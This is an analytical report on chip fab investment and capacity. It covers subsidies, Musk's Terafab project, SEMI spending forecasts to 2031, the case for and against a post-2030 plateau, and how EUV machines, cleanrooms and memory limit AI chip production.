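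Foundries have taken advance payments from customers before. When GlobalFoundries went public in 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, it had long-term contracts worth more than $19.5 billion, including about $2.5 billion in advance payments and capacity reservation fees. When demand weakened in 2023, some customers paid to get out of their commitments, so the contracts gave GlobalFoundries some protection but didn't keep its fabs full. AI companies may also find it harder to prepay now than a few years ago, because the largest hyperscalers already spend about as much as their businesses bring in.

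Governments can also change the calculation. In 2022 the US Congress created a tax credit worth 25 percent of a company's investment in a chip fab, and in 2025 it raised the credit to 35 percent. The higher credit would be worth $8.75 billion on the whole cost of the example fab. If the company received it when production started, the fab would slightly more than break even in the 60 percent scenario. But part of the credit only offsets the higher cost of building in America. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first, and by three to four later.

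Direct grants are usually much smaller. TSMC's federal grant of up to $6.6 billion was about a tenth of the $65 billion it then planned to invest in Arizona. Texas's $250 million grant to Samsung was about 5 percent of the cost of a project of more than $4.73 billion, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To Samsung Austin Semiconductor* (2025). Grants of that size rarely determine whether a company builds a fab, though they might affect its choice of location.

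China goes further, because its government wants domestic chips even if they earn a poor return. In 2024 it set up the third phase of a national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The same year SMIC, China's largest foundry, spent $7.3 billion on capital equipment and buildings, on revenue of $8.0 billion. A foundry that answered mainly to private shareholders couldn't spend that share of its revenue for long. State money can keep Chinese fab spending rising through a glut, but export controls stop SMIC from buying EUV machines, so most of the new capacity is for older nodes. That capacity adds little to the supply of leading AI chips outside China, and it makes private companies warier of building older-node fabs.

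### Terafab, a fab built by its customers

A large buyer can also build its own fab. It then bears the risks of both an empty fab and a chip shortage, and can weigh one against the other. Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla are trying this with Terafab, a complex in Grimes County, Texas, that would make logic and memory chips and package them on one site. Musk first tried to buy existing fabs from Intel, TSMC and Micron, but all three refused, according to iXBT's *Intel, TSMC и Micron отказали Маску в покупке заводов для производства ИИ-чипов* (2026).

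The first phase of Elon Musk's chip factory in Grimes County, Texas, will cost more than $16.8 billion, and the state is contributing a $30 million grant and tax incentives, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026). Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) reported that construction began in October 2026 and that earlier planning documents put the cost at $55 billion initially and up to $119 billion after expansions. As of October, Tesla and SpaceX had not settled who would pay for what, according to finanzen.at's *SpaceX and Tesla Are Both Betting Big on This $100 Billion Business* (2026).

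On December 3 Tesla wrote that it would start commissioning machines in its chip fab at Giga Texas, near Austin, in the first half of 2027. It expects a first test chip around that June and still aims for volume production in late 2028. According to the post, quoted in Zakon.kz's *Крупнейшее здание на Земле уже строят* (2026), Terafab would produce a million wafers a month after 2032. Terafab has told suppliers that about 700,000 of these would be for memory and 300,000 for logic, and it is considering buying up to 100 EUV machines by 2030, for about $40 billion, according to *Илон Маск может купить 100 передовых литографов ASML для своего мегазавода Terafab* (2026).

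The plan would cost far more than its budget. At the cost IBS forecast for a 2-nanometre fab, $16.8 billion would buy capacity for about 30,000 wafers a month. Logic capacity of 300,000 wafers a month would cost about $170 billion, well above the highest figure in the planning documents, and the memory fabs would add to that. For comparison, TSMC expects to make 120,000 wafers a month at 2 nanometres by the end of 2026.

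Terafab's schedule is also doubtful. Suppliers and analysts have questioned both the timing and the demand (Hsiao, 2026, *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity*). Terafab plans to use Intel's 14A process, so it doesn't have to develop its own, but it still has to learn to run a fab with a good yield. In the worked example, a one-year delay halves the value of a fab that sells everything it makes.

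TSMC might join Terafab. Wei confirmed in October that TSMC was in talks about using some of Terafab's space, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*. He insisted that TSMC would have to run any fab it joined, while Musk wants to keep control of the complex and would at most lease part of it. The two sides had not reached an agreement. TSMC had also sent teams to Texas to look for its own sites, so Terafab may increase the supply of chips by influencing TSMC's plans before it makes many chips itself.

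## Forecasts of fab spending to 2030 and after

TSMC's rising budget is part of an industry-wide boom. SEMI, the trade association for companies that supply chip factories, expects yearly spending on fab equipment to double between 2025 and 2029, then fall by 6 percent in 2030. That would be a dip rather than a lasting plateau, and SEMI has already moved the weak year in its forecast to a later date twice in twelve months. Spending after 2029 depends mostly on how much money AI is earning by then.

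### What chipmakers have spent

Equipment makes up most of capital spending. The table compares SEMI's figures for worldwide equipment sales with chip sales from WSTS, the industry's statistics organisation.

| Year | Equipment sales ($ billion) | Chip sales ($ billion) | Equipment as a share of chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 37 | 335 | 11% |
| 2016 | 41 | 339 | 12% |
| 2017 | 57 | 412 | 14% |
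| 2018 | 65 | 469 | 14% |
| 2019 | 60 | 412 | 15% |
| 2020 | 71 | 440 | 16% |
| 2021 | 103 | 556 | 18% |
| 2022 | 108 | 574 | 19% |
| 2023 | 106 | 527 | 20% |
| 2024 | 117 | 631 | 19% |
| 2025 | 135 | 792 | 17% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 166 | 1,500 | 11% |

SEMI (2026) made its equipment forecast for 2026 in July. WSTS made its chip forecast in June, and Huang (2026) reported it in *AI supercycle could drive semiconductor market beyond US$2 trillion by 2030*.

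Equipment sales fell by 7 percent in 2019 and then rose to a record in 2020. In 2021 Nenni asked in *Is there a semiconductor glut on the horizon?* whether chipmakers were building too much. Sales fell much further after the dot-com boom, dropping by more than half within two years of their $47.7 billion peak in 2000, and they didn't pass that peak until 2017. That is the closest precedent for a long investment plateau. A plateau of that length would do more damage now than it did then, when computing kept getting cheaper, largely because transistors did.

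Total capital spending, which also includes buildings, rose from about $102 billion in 2019 to $153 billion in 2021 and $182 billion in 2022, according to estimates by the research firm IC Insights (Tom's Hardware, *Semiconductor Industry CapEx Set for Steepest Decline Since 2008*; SemiMedia). Another firm, Semiconductor Intelligence, put it at $166 billion in 2025 and forecast $200 billion for 2026 (van Gerven, *Semiconductor capex to jump 20 percent in 2026*, April 2026). The two firms may count differently, but spending in 2025 seems to have been about 9 percent below its 2022 level, even before adjusting for inflation. AI compute grew several-fold over the same three years.

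Van Gerven noted that the $200 billion would be only 19 percent of chip sales, below the historical average, and suggested that the industry might not be heading for overcapacity. The later WSTS sales forecast lowers the share to 13 percent. This is poor evidence that chipmakers are limiting investment, because the share fell as a result of soaring memory prices. The market researcher Gartner expects memory sales to rise from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026, according to IT-Online's *Semiconductor revenue on track to hit $1,6trn this year* (2026). If memory sales had stayed at their 2025 level, the $200 billion would be 21 percent of chip sales, about the same as in 2025.

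### SEMI's forecast for 2030

SEMI's outlook for fabs that use 300 mm wafers covers the factories that matter for AI, and its newest edition extends to 2031. The table shows how SEMI's forecast for yearly equipment spending has changed, in billions of dollars.

| Edition | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 116 | 120 | 138 | | | |
| April 2026 | 133 | 151 | 155 | 172 | | |
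| Third quarter of 2026 | 149 | 173 | 194 | 227 | 213 | 233 |

SEMI's October 2025 figures add up to $374 billion for 2026 to 2028 (SEMI, 2025). That total rose to $439 billion in the April edition of SEMI (2026) and is now about $516 billion. In the last row, the 2029 figure comes from Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026), and most of the others are calculated from the growth rates in SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026).

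On these numbers, spending in 2031 would be about 2 percent higher than in 2029, less than two years of normal inflation. That would meet the definition of an investment plateau, though a short one.

The 2030 dip is only weak evidence that spending will level off, though. SEMI builds its forecast mainly from individual fab projects, and companies haven't yet announced many of the projects they will equip in 2030. Until they do, this kind of forecast tends to show low growth in its last years. In October 2025, SEMI forecast the slowest growth for 2027, at 4 percent. By April, it forecast the slowest growth for 2028, at 3 percent, but it now expects 12 percent growth in 2028.

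Forecasts of construction spending are some evidence for the dip. Evertiq reports that SEMI expects construction spending on 300 mm fabs to rise by 33 percent in 2027, to $63.3 billion, but by only 8 percent in 2028. If companies don't add more projects for 2028, they will have fewer new buildings to equip around 2030.

Other forecasters expect more spending before then. KLA, which makes inspection tools, told investors that sales of wafer fab equipment would exceed $200 billion in 2027 (Chen, *KLA*, 2026), compared with about $175 billion in SEMI's July forecast. Goldman Sachs expects $218 billion in 2027 and $281 billion in 2028 (Deep News, *Goldman Sachs Lifts Global Fab Equipment Spending Forecasts Sharply*, 2026). These figures cover all wafer sizes but exclude packaging and testing. KLA's estimate for 2027 deserves some weight because toolmakers receive orders well before they deliver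 the tools.

### More money, but few more wafers

Capacity is growing much more slowly than spending. SEMI expects equipment spending on 300 mm fabs to rise by 31 percent in 2026, while installed capacity grows by 7 percent that year and about 8 percent a year from then through 2029. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026), which covers wafers of all sizes, puts equipment spending at $159 billion in 2026 and $180 billion in 2027, and capacity growth at 5 and 6 percent.

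The gap between spending and wafer capacity is clearest in memory. In June SEMI (2026) forecast that memory makers would spend $52 billion on 300 mm equipment in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, while their capacity would rise from 4.1 million to 4.2 million wafers a month. Much of the money pays for converting existing lines to newer processes, which get more bits from each wafer but take more steps. Memory output therefore grows faster than wafer capacity but more slowly than spending.

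Leading-edge capacity is growing faster than the rest. In June 2025, SEMI (2025) forecast that capacity at 7 nanometres and below would grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028, or about 14 percent a year. It expected yearly spending on equipment for those nodes to rise from $26 billion to over $50 billion, and capacity at 2 nanometres and below to rise from under 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to over 500,000 in 2028. The 1.4 million figure is probably too low, because in the past year SEMI has raised its forecast of all 300 mm spending for 2028 by 40 percent.

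SEMI's *The Plateau Paradox* (2025) described the chip market as being in an "extended plateau", meaning that revenue was growing at a high but steady rate, not that fab spending was flat. In the second quarter of 2025, equipment investment was 2.4 times its level in early 2019, while wafer shipments were up only 10 percent.

### Why sales forecasts say little about capacity

Forecasts of chip sales have risen even faster than forecasts of fab spending. 李 reported in *麦肯锡上调2030年半导体预测44%至2.3万亿美元* that the consultancy McKinsey raised its central estimate for 2030 in September 2026 from $1.6 trillion to $2.3 trillion, with a range of $1.7 trillion to $2.6 trillion. McKinsey expects the number of wafers to grow by about 7 percent a year, much as before. Nearly all of the extra $700 billion comes from higher prices and a shift towards more expensive chips. Chen (2026) reports in *Chip revenue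 heads to US$2.4 trillion on price, not volume, Yole says* that the research firm Yole likewise expects sales of $2.4 trillion in 2031 with barely more silicon shipped than today.

Gartner attributes 83 percent of the growth in chip sales in 2026 to memory. McKinsey found that DRAM, the type of memory that HBM is made from, costs about six times as much as it did in early 2023. The firm thinks supply could start to catch up with demand around 2027, after which prices would fall.

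The forecasts also imply that sales growth will slow sharply after 2027. TechInsights' *Chip Observer* (2026) puts sales above $2 trillion in 2027, and Gartner expects $1.94 trillion. From there, sales need to grow only 5 or 6 percent a year to reach McKinsey's $2.3 trillion in 2030, and McKinsey counts more than most forecasters do. Its *Hiding in plain sight*, for example, includes the value of chips that phone makers design for themselves. A chipmaker that expects its revenue to grow that slowly has less reason to keep raising its budget by double digits.

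### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of chip industry spending have been both too high and too low. In early 2022, with many foundries running at full capacity, IC Insights expected capital spending of $190.4 billion that year. By November, IC Insights (2022) had cut the estimate to $181.7 billion and expected a 19 percent fall in 2023. In March 2023, SEMI's *Global Fab Equipment Spending on Track for 2024 Recovery After 2023 Slowdown* (2023) predicted a 22 percent drop in equipment spending that year. Total equipment sales fell by only about 1 percent, largely because Chinese chipmakers bought so many tools.

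Most forecasts since then have been too low, and SEMI lowered one of its own for a while. In September 2024, SEMI (2024) expected 300 mm fabs to spend $400 billion on equipment from 2025 to 2027. A year later its forecast for those years totaled $343 billion, and its current forecast totals about $436 billion.

Forecasters who were pessimistic about AI have been less accurate. In February 2025, two analysts predicted that hyperscaler spending would stall that year (van Gerven 2025, *Analysts*). Malcolm Penn of the research firm Future Horizons forecast that chip sales would grow about 12 percent in 2026 and dismissed the idea of a trillion-dollar market (Flaherty, *Warning signs for semiconductor market in AI boom*). Sales are on course to grow about 90 percent. TechInsights once expected sales to pass $1 trillion only in 2030, after a possible decline in 2027 (SemiMedia, *TechInsights*).

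SEMI's forecasts for a given year have changed by 40 percent within twelve months, so a predicted fall of 6 percent four years ahead is well within that margin of error.

### The case for a plateau

The chip forecasts require enormous spending on data centres, and AI revenue has to keep pace with it. McKinsey expects sales of chips for servers and data centres to grow from $330 billion in 2025 to $1.2 trillion in 2030. If chips make up about half the value of a data centre, as Hutcheson estimates, buyers would have to spend around $2.4 trillion that year. In November 2025 the bank UBS forecast AI capital spending of only $1.3 trillion in 2030, according to *The semiconductor industry is showing restraint amid AI boom* (van Gerven, 2025). That forecast was probably too cautious, since UBS expected $572 billion for 2026 and the five largest hyperscalers alone now plan about $800 billion. Buyers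 would still need enough revenue to pay for the difference. The best evidence of demand in KPMG's *2026 Global Semiconductor Industry Outlook* (2026) is that data centres were a record 92.4 percent full in mid-2025. Companies were using the space, but they may not have been earning enough from it to pay for the chips.

Buyers also have limited cash and credit. The hyperscalers plan to raise their capital spending to $1 trillion in 2027, and Epoch AI found that their spending was about to exceed the cash their businesses generate. They will have to fund further growth with higher earnings, borrowing or outside investment. In October 2026 Samsung's shares fell despite record profits because investors doubted that the boom would last, according to The Irish Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening* (2026). Chipmakers have plenty of money for now, but their profits depend on the same few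 buyers. Samsung's third-quarter profit was $80.5 billion, according to Fortune's *AI's insatiable appetite for chips helps Samsung rake in a record* (2026), twice what Semiconductor Intelligence expected it to spend on chip factories in the whole year.

AI cannot keep taking capacity from phones and PCs. Micron has already moved about a third of its capacity for those devices to data-centre products, according to Evertiq's *The semiconductor industry as it is, not as it is told* (2026). Samsung's phone division made its first quarterly loss in the second quarter of 2026 because memory had become so expensive. Gartner expects high memory prices to destroy or delay demand outside AI into 2028, as Network World's *AI is turning the semiconductor market into a $1.6 trillion industry* reported. Without more capacity to take from other devices, AI companies would need new fabs to get more chips,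 so this limit is a good reason to expect slower growth in AI compute but not lower fab spending.

New nodes no longer make transistors much cheaper. This can raise fab spending in the short run, but it also gives customers less reason to upgrade. McKinsey found that the prices of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers are rising by at least 2 percent a year, whereas 28-nanometre wafers got about 10 percent cheaper each year when they were new. Makers of cheaper products may stay on old nodes, which would leave chipmakers dependent on AI. If AI demand then fell, the newest fabs would have few other customers.

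The strongest historical argument is that booms in chip spending tend to end in gluts. In 2021, SemiWiki published a rule that Semiconductor Intelligence had derived from the years since 1984. When capital spending grew by more than 56 percent in a year, chip sales fell or slowed sharply the next year. When it grew by 27 to 56 percent, sales fell within two or three years. Spending grew by 35 percent in 2021, so the firm predicted a contraction in 2023, according to eeNews Analog's *A forecast of when the chip market will decline*. SemiWiki reported that sales stayed below their year-earlier level for five quarters, until late 2023.

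Forecast spending growth for 2026 is just below the rule's 27 percent threshold. The April forecast of $200 billion implies growth of 20 percent, and TSMC's later increase raises that to about 25 percent. If other companies have raised their budgets by even $3 billion in total since April, growth will exceed the threshold and the rule will predict a fall in chip sales by 2029. That prediction would be easy to fulfil, however, because chip sales fall every few years anyway.

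Chipmakers say contracts protect them better this time. Samsung has signed agreements of at least five years with the five largest data-centre companies, and it expects such deals to cover 60 to 70 percent of its capacity in the longer term, according to Business Standard's *Samsung sees chip shortage extending to 2028, signs long-term supply deals*. The agreements include advance payments and minimum prices. These terms are stronger than memory makers used to get, but customers may still pay to end their contracts, as some GlobalFoundries customers did. Samsung would also gain little from enforcing terms that bankrupted its largest customers.

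Future Horizons takes the most pessimistic view. Its *SMU Market Update* (June 2026) argued that growth driven by higher prices rather than by more chips sold was untenable and that a correction was inevitable, though the firm acknowledged that it was alone in this opinion. Its forecast for 2026 was badly wrong, but it is right that prices can fall much faster than they rose, as memory prices have before.

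### The case against a plateau

Chips are scarce, and their makers expect them to stay scarce for years. Samsung told analysts in July that the memory shortage would worsen in 2027 and continue in 2028. Evertiq reported that the largest buyers' purchase commitments rose from about $250 billion to $600 billion within a few quarters. This is good evidence that spending will keep growing until 2028, but weak evidence about later years. Foundries were also full in early 2022, and before the end of that year IC Insights forecast the steepest fall in capital spending since the financial crisis. Buyers who fear a shortage also tend to order more than they need, so reported demand is highest just before a boom ends.

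Many of the fabs planned for the end of the decade are already under way. SEMI expects companies to start building 20 new 300 mm fabs or production lines in 2026 and 18 in 2027. According to *Fab Tracker Q226* (2026), Micron plans to start production at a new plant in Japan in the second half of 2028 and at its New York complex in 2030, and to raise its capital spending from about $27 billion in 2026 to $40 billion in 2027. Samsung hopes to begin mass production at a second Texas fab in 2030. These projects make a sharp fall in spending before 2029 less likely. But companies can still delay buying the tools, so the 2030 projects are more plans than commitments.

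Governments also have reasons to support fab construction when the market is weak. SEMI expects China to remain the largest buyer of equipment through 2028, and spending in the Americas to rise from $18.1 billion in 2026 to $40.6 billion in 2029. TechInsights also lists support from the European Union's proposed second Chips Act and from Japan, which gave the foundry Rapidus more money in 2026. Public money could make a slump shallower, as Chinese purchases did in 2023, but it is unlikely to replace the hyperscalers' demand.

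The most important argument against a plateau is that more capable AI could bring in enough revenue to pay for continued growth. Workers worldwide earn roughly $60 trillion a year, and the $2.4 trillion of data-centre spending that McKinsey's forecast implies for 2030 is 4 percent of that. If AI systems did work worth 10 percent of the world's wages, and AI companies kept half of that value, they would take in $3 trillion a year. That would cover the spending and leave some money for electricity and staff. AI companies earn only a small fraction of this today, so their revenue would have to grow many times over within about four years. If it did, chipmakers would have a strong reason to keep increasing fab spending well past 2030. If revenue fell far short, contracts and subsidies would delay a slump but wouldn't prevent it.

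### Three paths after 2030

The table shows three illustrative paths for yearly equipment spending in 300 mm fabs, in billions of 2029 dollars. All start from SEMI's forecast of $227 billion in 2029.

| Path | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 | Total, 2030–35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 percent a year | 250 | 302 | 402 | 1,930 |
| Flat | 227 | 227 | 227 | 1,360 |
| Fall of 30 percent, then growth of 15 percent a year | 159 | 210 | 320 | 1,390 |

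If spending slumped and then recovered strongly, chipmakers would buy about as much equipment over six years as they would if spending stayed flat, but they would buy much less in the first three years and much more in the last three.

Continued growth would show up early in construction data. SEMI's count of new projects for 2028 would have to stay near 20, and its forecast for construction spending that year would have to rise. Hyperscalers would raise their 2028 budgets well above $1 trillion and fund more of that spending from AI revenue than from debt. SEMI would also probably push its forecast dip to a later year again.

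If spending is going to level off, chipmakers will probably stop starting new buildings but keep upgrading existing ones. Capacity growth would then fall below SEMI's 8 percent a year while equipment sales remained high. Memory prices would ease towards the minimum in long-term contracts without collapsing. Hyperscalers would hold their budgets steady as a share of revenue, as they did for years before the AI boom.

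A slump would probably start in memory. In late 2022 IC Insights expected memory makers to cut capital spending by 25 percent in 2023, a deeper cut than it expected for the industry as a whole. The warning signs would be falling memory prices while stocks of unsold chips grow, customers asking to renegotiate contracts, and toolmakers reporting that chipmakers want to postpone deliveries. All of these can appear within a few months, whereas signs of growth or levelling off take a year or more to become clear.

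A slump followed by a recovery fits the industry's history best, and SEMI forecasts a mild version of this for 2030 and 2031. Spending has never stayed level for long. Even between 2000 and 2017, when equipment sales did not pass their old peak, they repeatedly rose and fell by a third or more. A long plateau in fab spending after 2030 would probably be several slumps in a row, each followed by a recovery that stops short of the 2029 level.

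## How fast chip production can expand

AI chip output can't grow as fast as budgets can, because chipmakers have to wait for EUV machines, cleanroom space, memory to go with the logic chips, and skilled workers. Memory and cleanroom space are the scarcest of these in 2026, and EUV machines will probably be the bigger constraint from about 2028. Even with these limits, AI chip output could grow several-fold by 2030.

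### How many EUV machines a gigawatt takes

In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026), SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel calculated how much AI hardware the world's EUV machines could support. He measured the hardware in gigawatts of data-centre power and used Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, as his example.

A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers from the 5-nanometre family and 170,000 DRAM wafers. An N3 wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, 20 of them with EUV, so the N3 wafers need 1.1 million EUV passes. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million, which implies about five passes per DRAM wafer if a 5-nanometre wafer needs 15.

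Patel assumed that a machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and works 90 percent of the time:

*passes per machine per year = 75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000*

Two million passes therefore keep about 3.4 machines busy for a year, which Patel rounded up to 3.5. He estimated that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 machines, and that ASML would ship about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. That would bring the total to about 700 by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if the machines were used for nothing else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week in 2030, which is about a quarter of that rate.

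EUV machines are not yet the main limit on chip production. Patel expected companies to install about 20 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States in 2026. By his ratio of about 3.5 machines per gigawatt, making the chips for that capacity takes about 70 machines, a quarter of those in use at the start of the year.

### How firm the ceiling is

The figure of 75 wafers an hour is the least certain number in the calculation. ASML's *Strategic report* (2026) lists its current model at 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous one. Real production is slower because ASML rates its machines at a low dose of light, while chipmakers use higher doses to limit random defects. Many of the machines in use are also older models.

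Patel left out future improvements to keep the calculation simple. The next model, due in early 2027, is rated at 260 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). A brighter light source should allow about 330 by 2031, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). ASML also sells upgrades that speed up machines already in fabs. An average of 100 wafers an hour in real production by 2030 is therefore quite plausible.

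ASML now plans to ship machines faster than Patel expected. It shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025, and in April 2026 it planned to ship at least 60 that year and 80 the next. In July ASML (2026) raised these plans to about 65 in 2026 and 30 percent more in 2027, and said it was looking into another 30 percent increase for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML would reach the rate Patel expected for the end of the decade about two years early. In October it said even this would not meet demand and it was looking for ways to add more than 30 percent in 2028, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

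Chipmakers would have about 755 machines at the end of 2030 if output then stayed at 110 a year, or about 865 if it kept growing by 30 percent a year. But chips from a new production line reach shops more than a year after the lithography machine is delivered, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Chips sold in 2030 will therefore come mostly from machines delivered by the end of 2028, of which there should be about 535, and Patel's total of 700 is a better guide to 2031.

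EUV machines also can't all be used for AI chips, because the chips in phones, PCs and ordinary servers need EUV too. The table varies all three inputs but keeps Patel's figure of 2 million passes per gigawatt.

| EUV machines | Wafers per hour | AI's share | AI chips per year (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 75 | 100% | 207 |
| 700 | 75 | 50% | 103 |
| 700 | 100 | 50% | 138 |
| 535 | 75 | 50% | 79 |
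| 535 | 100 | 70% | 148 |
| 865 | 100 | 70% | 239 |

For 2030, a ceiling of 80 to 150 gigawatts is more realistic than 200. The ceiling could be lower if making memory requires more EUV passes. On its July call, ASML (2026) told investors that DRAM makers are increasingly replacing several exposures on older lithography machines with a single EUV exposure. If a DRAM wafer needed eight EUV passes instead of five, a gigawatt would take 2.5 million passes and every figure in the table would fall by a fifth.

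From the start of 2026 to the end of 2028, the number of machines grows by about 25 percent a year. Once AI chip production can't use a larger share of them, it can grow faster than that only if the machines get faster or each wafer needs fewer passes.

### Why ASML doesn't simply build more

Making the chips for one gigawatt of AI compute each year takes 3.5 ASML machines, which together cost about $1.2 billion. The gigawatt itself costs about $50 billion. Over ten years of use, the machines cost about $120 million per gigawatt, or a quarter of one percent of the total. AI companies could therefore pay ASML twice as much with little effect on their overall costs.

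However, more money can't quickly increase the supply of parts for EUV machines. Each machine makes EUV light by hitting falling tin droplets with a laser, three times per droplet. Mirrors then guide the light, because glass absorbs it. The stages that carry the mask and the wafer accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration due to gravity, yet each layer of the chip has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, and many of them have specialised suppliers of their own.

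The tightest constraint is at the German company Zeiss, the only maker of the optics for ASML's EUV machines. According to *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (James, 2026), ASML's annual report names Zeiss's capacity as the limit on ASML's output. Patel thinks each machine has about 18 mirrors, so building 110 machines a year would take about 2,000 mirrors. A mirror can take several months to make. Zeiss then checks its surface to within a fraction of a nanometre, in vacuum chambers that weigh more than 150 tonnes (*Zeiss расширяет производство сложнейшей оптики, без которой невозможен выпуск 2-нанометровых чипов*, 2026).

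Zeiss broke ground on a 25,000-square-metre expansion in May 2022, but staff moved into a new office building there only in July 2026, according to Evertiq's *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets* (2026). By the end of 2025, ASML had lent Zeiss €1.91 billion and paid it another €1.19 billion for future deliveries, so lack of funding doesn't explain the slow pace.

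ASML can expand its own assembly more easily. According to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company plans to meet demand without new cleanroom space, partly by cutting assembly time per machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. That change alone would let it produce about 40 percent more machines in the same cleanroom space.

Patel also blames caution. He thinks the industry needs a couple of hundred machines a year, but ASML and its suppliers have lived through several busts and don't expect that much demand. Each company in the chain builds a little less than its customer asks for, much as TSMC does, and the shortfalls add up. His explanation is less convincing now than it was in March, because ASML is raising its output. Going from 44 machines in 2025 to 110 in 2028 would multiply output by 2.5, though it would take about three years.

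Higher prices should give ASML more reason to expand. Patel called ASML one of the most generous companies in the world because it had never raised prices by more than its machines improved. ASML has since agreed with its main customers to price new machines by their value, and expects the full effect from 2028. Patel also suggested that an investor could pay ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten machines two years later, which would at least signal demand. Customers are already signaling demand by asking to order machines for 2029 and 2030. Terafab alone is considering up to 100 machines by 2030, nearly as many as ASML may be able to make in 2028.

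A rival to ASML is unlikely to add much to the supply of EUV machines by 2030. Patel expects China to have working machines by then but not to make many, since ASML took five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production. He also thinks a simpler technology is very unlikely to replace EUV by then.

### Cleanrooms

Many chipmakers couldn't use more machines now because they lack the cleanroom space for them. Patel considers cleanrooms the tightest limit in 2026 and 2027, especially for memory. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. After AI pushed prices up, they took another three to six months to start building again, so Patel expects little new space before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron bought a fab from a Taiwanese company that made older chips. Chipmakers can't use ordinary factory buildings because a fab has to replace all its air about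 every three seconds to keep particles off the wafers.

Estimates of how long a new fab takes vary because they cover different stages. The economic model *GATE* (2025) relies on a study of 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three to five years. This longer range may include planning, permits and the ramp-up to full output.

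GATE also includes an extra cost for expanding quickly. In most economic models, this cost grows with the square of the pace, so doubling the pace makes it four times as large. For AI hardware, GATE assumes the fourth power, which makes it 16 times as large. This exponent is assumed rather than measured, but a steep cost is consistent with chipmakers' plans to spend much more on equipment in 2026 and 2027 while their wafer capacity grows by only a few percent a year.

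The shortage of cleanrooms should ease first. SEMI counts 38 new 300 mm fabs or production lines started in 2026 and 2027, which will add a lot of space by 2029. Chipmakers will then need machines to fill it.

### Memory and packaging

In 2024, Epoch AI reported that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were limiting AI chip production. It estimated that planned expansions would still let one developer train a model on about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. It expected power to run short before chips did.

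According to Patel, the bottleneck since then has been TSMC's packaging in 2023 and 2024, power and data centres in 2025, and now the chips themselves. Packaging was easier to expand because it is much simpler than making the chips. He doesn't expect power to be a lasting problem in the United States, so chips now look more likely than power to run out first, the reverse of what Epoch AI expected.

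Epoch AI's figure of 100 million H100-equivalents still looks reachable. It allowed 1,700 watts for each H100, including cooling and other equipment. If newer chips do 1.6 times as much computation per watt, as the B200 does, 100 gigawatts of them equal about 94 million H100s. One developer would have only 10 to 40 percent of the world's AI chips, so the industry would need 250 million to a billion H100-equivalents in total. That is roughly three to ten years of output at 100 gigawatts a year, or fewer if efficiency keeps rising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that, if investment continues, chip production probably won't prevent the largest models from continuing to grow at current rates until 2030. One reason is that a leading company can take a larger share of the supply, though this doesn't increase the industry's total.

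Memory has become a bigger problem than Epoch AI's estimate suggested. By Patel's own numbers, memory could limit AI before EUV does. At 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts a year would take about 2.8 million wafers a month. SEMI expects all memory fabs, including those that make flash, to have capacity for 4.2 million a month in 2027. Even 100 gigawatts a year would take a third of that capacity. Newer processes will fit more bits on each wafer, but AI chips also keep using more memory.

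AI is already taking memory away from other devices. About 30 percent of the largest technology companies' capital spending in 2026 goes to memory, according to Patel, and AI buyers accept higher prices and longer contracts than phone makers do. At March 2026 prices, the 12 gigabytes of memory in an iPhone cost about $150, up from about $50. Makers of cheaper phones have less profit to absorb the increase, and Patel's analysts saw Xiaomi and Oppo cutting output of low-end and mid-range phones by half. Expensive phones hold more memory and will lose fewer sales, so the total memory used in phones will fall by a smaller percentage than the number of phones sold.

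Taking memory from phones is also an inefficient way to supply AI. HBM stores a quarter to a third as many bits per wafer as ordinary DRAM, so phone makers give up three or four gigabytes for each gigabyte of HBM.

AI chips could in principle use ordinary DRAM, which provides several times as many bits per wafer as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but data would reach them much more slowly. A stack of HBM4, the newest type, delivers about 2.5 terabytes per second through 11 to 13 mm of the chip's edge. Ordinary memory would deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes per second through the same length of edge, 20 to 40 times less. Slower chips might be good enough for agents that work overnight, but Patel doubts there is much demand for such chips, because the customers who pay the most also want fast answers.

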